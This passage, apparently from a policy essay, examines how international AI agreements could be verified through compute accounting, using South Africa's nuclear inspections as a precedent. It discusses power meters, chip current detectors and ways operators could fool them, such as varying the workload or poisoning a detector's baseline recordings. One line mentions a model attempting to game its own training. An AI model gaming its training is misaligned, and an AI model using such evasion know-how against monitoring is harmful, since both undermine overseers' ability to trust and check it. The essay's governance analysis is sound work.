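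Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call this method compute accounting. They start from an IAEA framework and want inspectors to check that declarations are both correct and complete. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how such accounts could prove that something was not done. An operator would show verifiable receipts for everything its chips had done, and if the receipts added up to the chips' full capacity, none would have been left for a forbidden training run.

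### Utilisation and the problem of the tails

Counting the chips is the easier part. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a method, proposed by Shavit the same year, in which inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the declared list and the operator has to produce those chips. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Even those 1,000 chips would matter, since running them for a year would just exceed the EU's threshold.

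Utilisation is much harder to establish. According to Baker and colleagues, it can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the programmers' skill. If inspectors believed the chips had averaged 40 per cent and the true figure was 42, they would miss about 6 × 10^25 operations. Inspectors had the same problem with the average U-235 content of South Africa's tails.

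One way around this is to assume a utilisation and count hours:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The 100,000 chips run for 876 million hours in a year. Suppose they run at 40 per cent utilisation and their owners honestly declare all the work. If inspectors assume 50 per cent, the declaration will account for only 701 million hours, and an honest state will seem to be hiding a fifth of its capacity. If inspectors assume 40 per cent but the programmers have secretly reached 50, the state can finish the declared work early and use the other 175 million hours for about 3 × 10^26 undeclared operations. Baker and colleagues prefer to assume high utilisation, which protects against cheating, and suggest helping honest operators to reach it, though that would mean giving technical help to a rival.

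Bookkeeping can also create gaps. Chips often repeat calculations during training because that takes less memory than storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that its operator describes as 10^25 operations, leaving out the repeats, although the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. If the training in the table had been declared in this way, the chips would have done 6 × 10^26 operations, and inspectors would have to establish that the extra 2 × 10^26 came from an accounting convention and not from a secret project.

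Electricity use offers a cross-check, as it did at the pilot enrichment plant. Inspectors could estimate the total number of operations by multiplying the energy the chips used by the operations they perform per unit of energy. That rate varies with the kind of work, the temperature and the cooling, so the total would be another estimate with its own margin of error.

Inspectors could sample South Africa's uranium tails years after the enrichment plant had closed, because the tails were still in their cylinders. A finished calculation, by contrast, leaves only heat, which is gone within minutes, so a computing balance for past years would depend entirely on records made at the time.

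### Meters, traffic records and witnesses

Much recent research aims to replace operators' own accounts with measurements. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied how to detect training with a meter on a data centre's main power supply. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. In simulations, the method recognised at least 96 per cent of training runs that operators did not try to hide, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time.

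They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked well was varying the amount of work in each step enormously. It concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small-scale tests, it also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent.

This extra computation would reduce how much training a gap in the computing balance could hide. If a state had to hide its training from the meter as well as from the accounts, an unexplained 6 × 10^25 operations would achieve only as much as 1.6 to 3.1 × 10^25 operations of ordinary training. The inspectors would also own the meter, whereas South Africa's electricity figures came from the AEC. But Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre of this kind, and other work with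 a similar rhythm can set off the alarm.

A sensor on each chip detects more. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a detector that learns what permitted work looks like from the electric current a chip draws. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of samples of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 100,000 chips each produced alarms that often, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They would have to combine signals from many chips before acting on any alarm.

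The detector's most serious weakness is that the operator could corrupt the recordings it learns from. If the operator secretly runs training while inspectors are recording "permitted" work, the detector may classify training as normal and never raise an alarm. Inspectors in South Africa would have faced the same problem if the plant logs had been false from the start.

Another proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would have inspectors keep a timestamped hash of the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, rather than the traffic itself. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The operator may later have to show that its declared work produces exactly the traffic that was hashed. This could reveal undeclared work in a known data centre, but the proposal does not deal with data centres that a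 state never declared.

People are the other source of evidence. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of staff, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a state could regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control. Since all of them would go, the government could not tell who had reported something. Interviews and foreign intelligence would add checks. These methods need no new technology, but the researchers concede that a government might find enough loyal staff to keep a secret. South Africa's government did so for well over a decade.

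Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that governments could do so after about five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could spread training over many small data centres and that treaties would have to cover secret military work. Their plan needs special hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where software could examine secret models and release little more than a verdict. The forecast is technically credible, but states would have to start building before they could be sure of an agreement.

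A more basic difficulty, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), is that experts can check nuclear declarations against objective physical measurements but have no comparable way to show in advance that an AI system will do harm. Even a perfect computing balance would show only how much training a state has done, not what the resulting models can do.

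Baker mentions South Africa briefly in the footnotes of his study of nuclear lessons. In one, he says that the country's cooperation helped the IAEA learn what it takes to verify that a state has no undeclared facilities. He draws much more on Iraq, whose secret programme persuaded governments to accept stronger inspections. Iraq suits his aim of learning how monitoring systems come about. But most of these AI proposals concern monitoring that begins once states have agreed to it, and South Africa is the better precedent for a state that has to account for earlier years, when nobody was monitoring it.

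### Chips outside the count

A balance covers only the chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI to show how many chips can be traced through public sources. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch had identified the owners of 15.7 million, but had located the buildings that held only about 15 per cent. Epoch looked only for large data centres, so a determined search would locate more chips. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, still had no known owner.

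New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms supply the special memory they need. If governments tracked every chip from the factory onwards, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. That search would resemble the check on South Africa's initial report.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 advanced chips. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, a data centre of that size would reach the EU's threshold in 29 days. A somewhat smaller one might escape notice and take only a few weeks longer to reach it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as developers learn to do more with less computing.

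Renting creates a different gap, because a developer can use chips in another country that don't appear in its own country's accounts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that each cloud company's records cover only its own machines, and a customer can split its work among several companies or countries. Host countries would have to report what foreign customers did, and inspectors would have to match those reports with the customers' declarations.

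States may have reasons to withhold a full list of their chips and suppliers. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so a full Chinese list would reveal any chips that had arrived despite the restrictions, and who had supplied them. China could declare how many chips it had but refuse to name the suppliers, as the AEC did with its uranium, but inspectors could then not check the number against the sellers' records.

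### Why deleting a model proves little

When South Africa melted down a bomb's core, the uranium in the resulting ingot could not also be in a weapon. Inspectors who weighed the ingots therefore learned how much uranium was no longer in weapons. Model weights are data that can be copied, so a state that deletes them in front of inspectors may still have other copies.

A copy of a model is also very easy to hide. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A drive that size fits in a pocket, and Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for one. They would rather account for chips, partly because data and algorithms have a small physical footprint.

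Model weights are more like South Africa's bomb drawings than its uranium because they can be copied. Someone could have copied the drawings before inspectors saw them burned, but that risk was tolerable because anyone with the drawings would still have needed highly enriched uranium, and South Africa's was under safeguards. Safeguards on chips could offer similar protection for AI, since a hidden model can't run without them. But the protection would be weaker, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Inspectors could probably notice a state using a hidden model on a national scale, but not on a few servers.

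The balance also misses models that a state did not train. If its spies stole the weights of a foreign model, the accounts would still be correct, because the state's own chips would have done none of the training. A state might therefore one day prove that it has declared all its large training runs, but it could not prove that it has no other powerful models.

Special hardware could limit copying in future. Baker and colleagues mention the possibility of encrypting weights so that only monitored chips can read them. This would have to start before anyone had made an unprotected copy, so it offers no assurance about the models that exist today.

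### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China, the two countries with the most to declare, have begun talks on AI, but not about declarations. Their officials met in September 2026, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in the same week. Their governments then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

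China and the US also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. The American government also said both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither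 side has explained how this would work.

None of the reported terms requires either country to list its chips, declare a training run or admit an inspector. The incident channel comes closest to such disclosure, because a government could use it to volunteer information the other lacked. An early and accurate warning about an accident would be modest evidence of good faith, especially if the other side could confirm it, but it would not show that the sender had reported every accident.

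The timing was poor for anything more ambitious. The United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, which gave China less reason to reveal how many chips it had. Each government also regards the other as its main competitor in AI, so inspectors who counted a country's chips and estimated how heavily they were used would be collecting information its rival wants.

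Baker draws some encouragement from nuclear history, in which the strongest inspection systems all followed weaker ones. The IAEA began by inspecting individual research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones. Two countries could likewise begin an AI agreement by exchanging lists of their largest civilian data centres. But those lists would reveal almost nothing about what else either country was doing, just as inspections at SAFARI-1 revealed nothing about the enrichment plant nearby.

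### Records to keep now

Inspectors in South Africa succeeded partly because the AEC had kept daily logs for fifteen years without expecting anyone to check them. AI developers and governments could keep equivalent records with later inspection in mind.

| Record | What it would let inspectors check | Could anyone reconstruct it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number, purchase, location and disposal of each chip | The number of chips | Partly, from the sellers' records |
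| Logs of which chips ran which job, including failed runs and experiments | Chip-hours and utilisation | No |
| Power readings, at least twice a second, from a meter the operator does not control | Whether a data centre was training or serving users | No |
| Code, data and intermediate copies of the model from each large training run | Whether the run happened as declared | No, unless the developer kept everything needed to repeat it |
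| Contracts and usage records for rented chips, in both countries | Work done abroad | Partly, from the other party |

The job logs are the most urgent to keep, because without them nobody could later estimate utilisation closely enough for the balance to be of much use. Records of experiments and abandoned runs need the same care as records of successful ones, because developers have little business reason to keep them well, just as the AEC's managers saw little point in weighing tails.

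Repeating part of a run requires technical details that are easy to lose. Chips round their results, and the rounding can depend on the order in which they add numbers. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend saving the random numbers a program used, how it grouped its inputs and the precision of its arithmetic. Otherwise an honest operator might not be able to reproduce its own results.

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data from inference would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of processing it, so cost is a weaker objection than privacy. The data may include medical records or state secrets. They suggest keeping only a random sample, which the inspectors would choose from a list of hashes without seeing the data itself. This would also prevent the operator from choosing which data is kept.

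Forgery is a greater danger with digital records than it was with paper ones. Computer files have no ink for a laboratory to date, and AI could generate thousands of false entries that are consistent with one another. Developers could guard against later tampering by publishing a hash of each day's logs or depositing it with a foreign institution. A log from 2026 could then stay secret for years, and anyone eventually shown it could confirm that it had not changed. An entry that was false when it was first logged would still pass, so inspectors would also need meters, samples and witnesses.

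*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that data centres that routinely made verifiable records could also use them later to settle questions about incidents, such as a model's attempt to game its own training. This gives developers a reason to keep the records even if no treaty follows.

How long records are kept also matters. If an AI treaty with the five-year retention rule from South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect in 2035, it would not cover records from before 2030. A state could then account for the models it is training now only if it had kept the records voluntarily.
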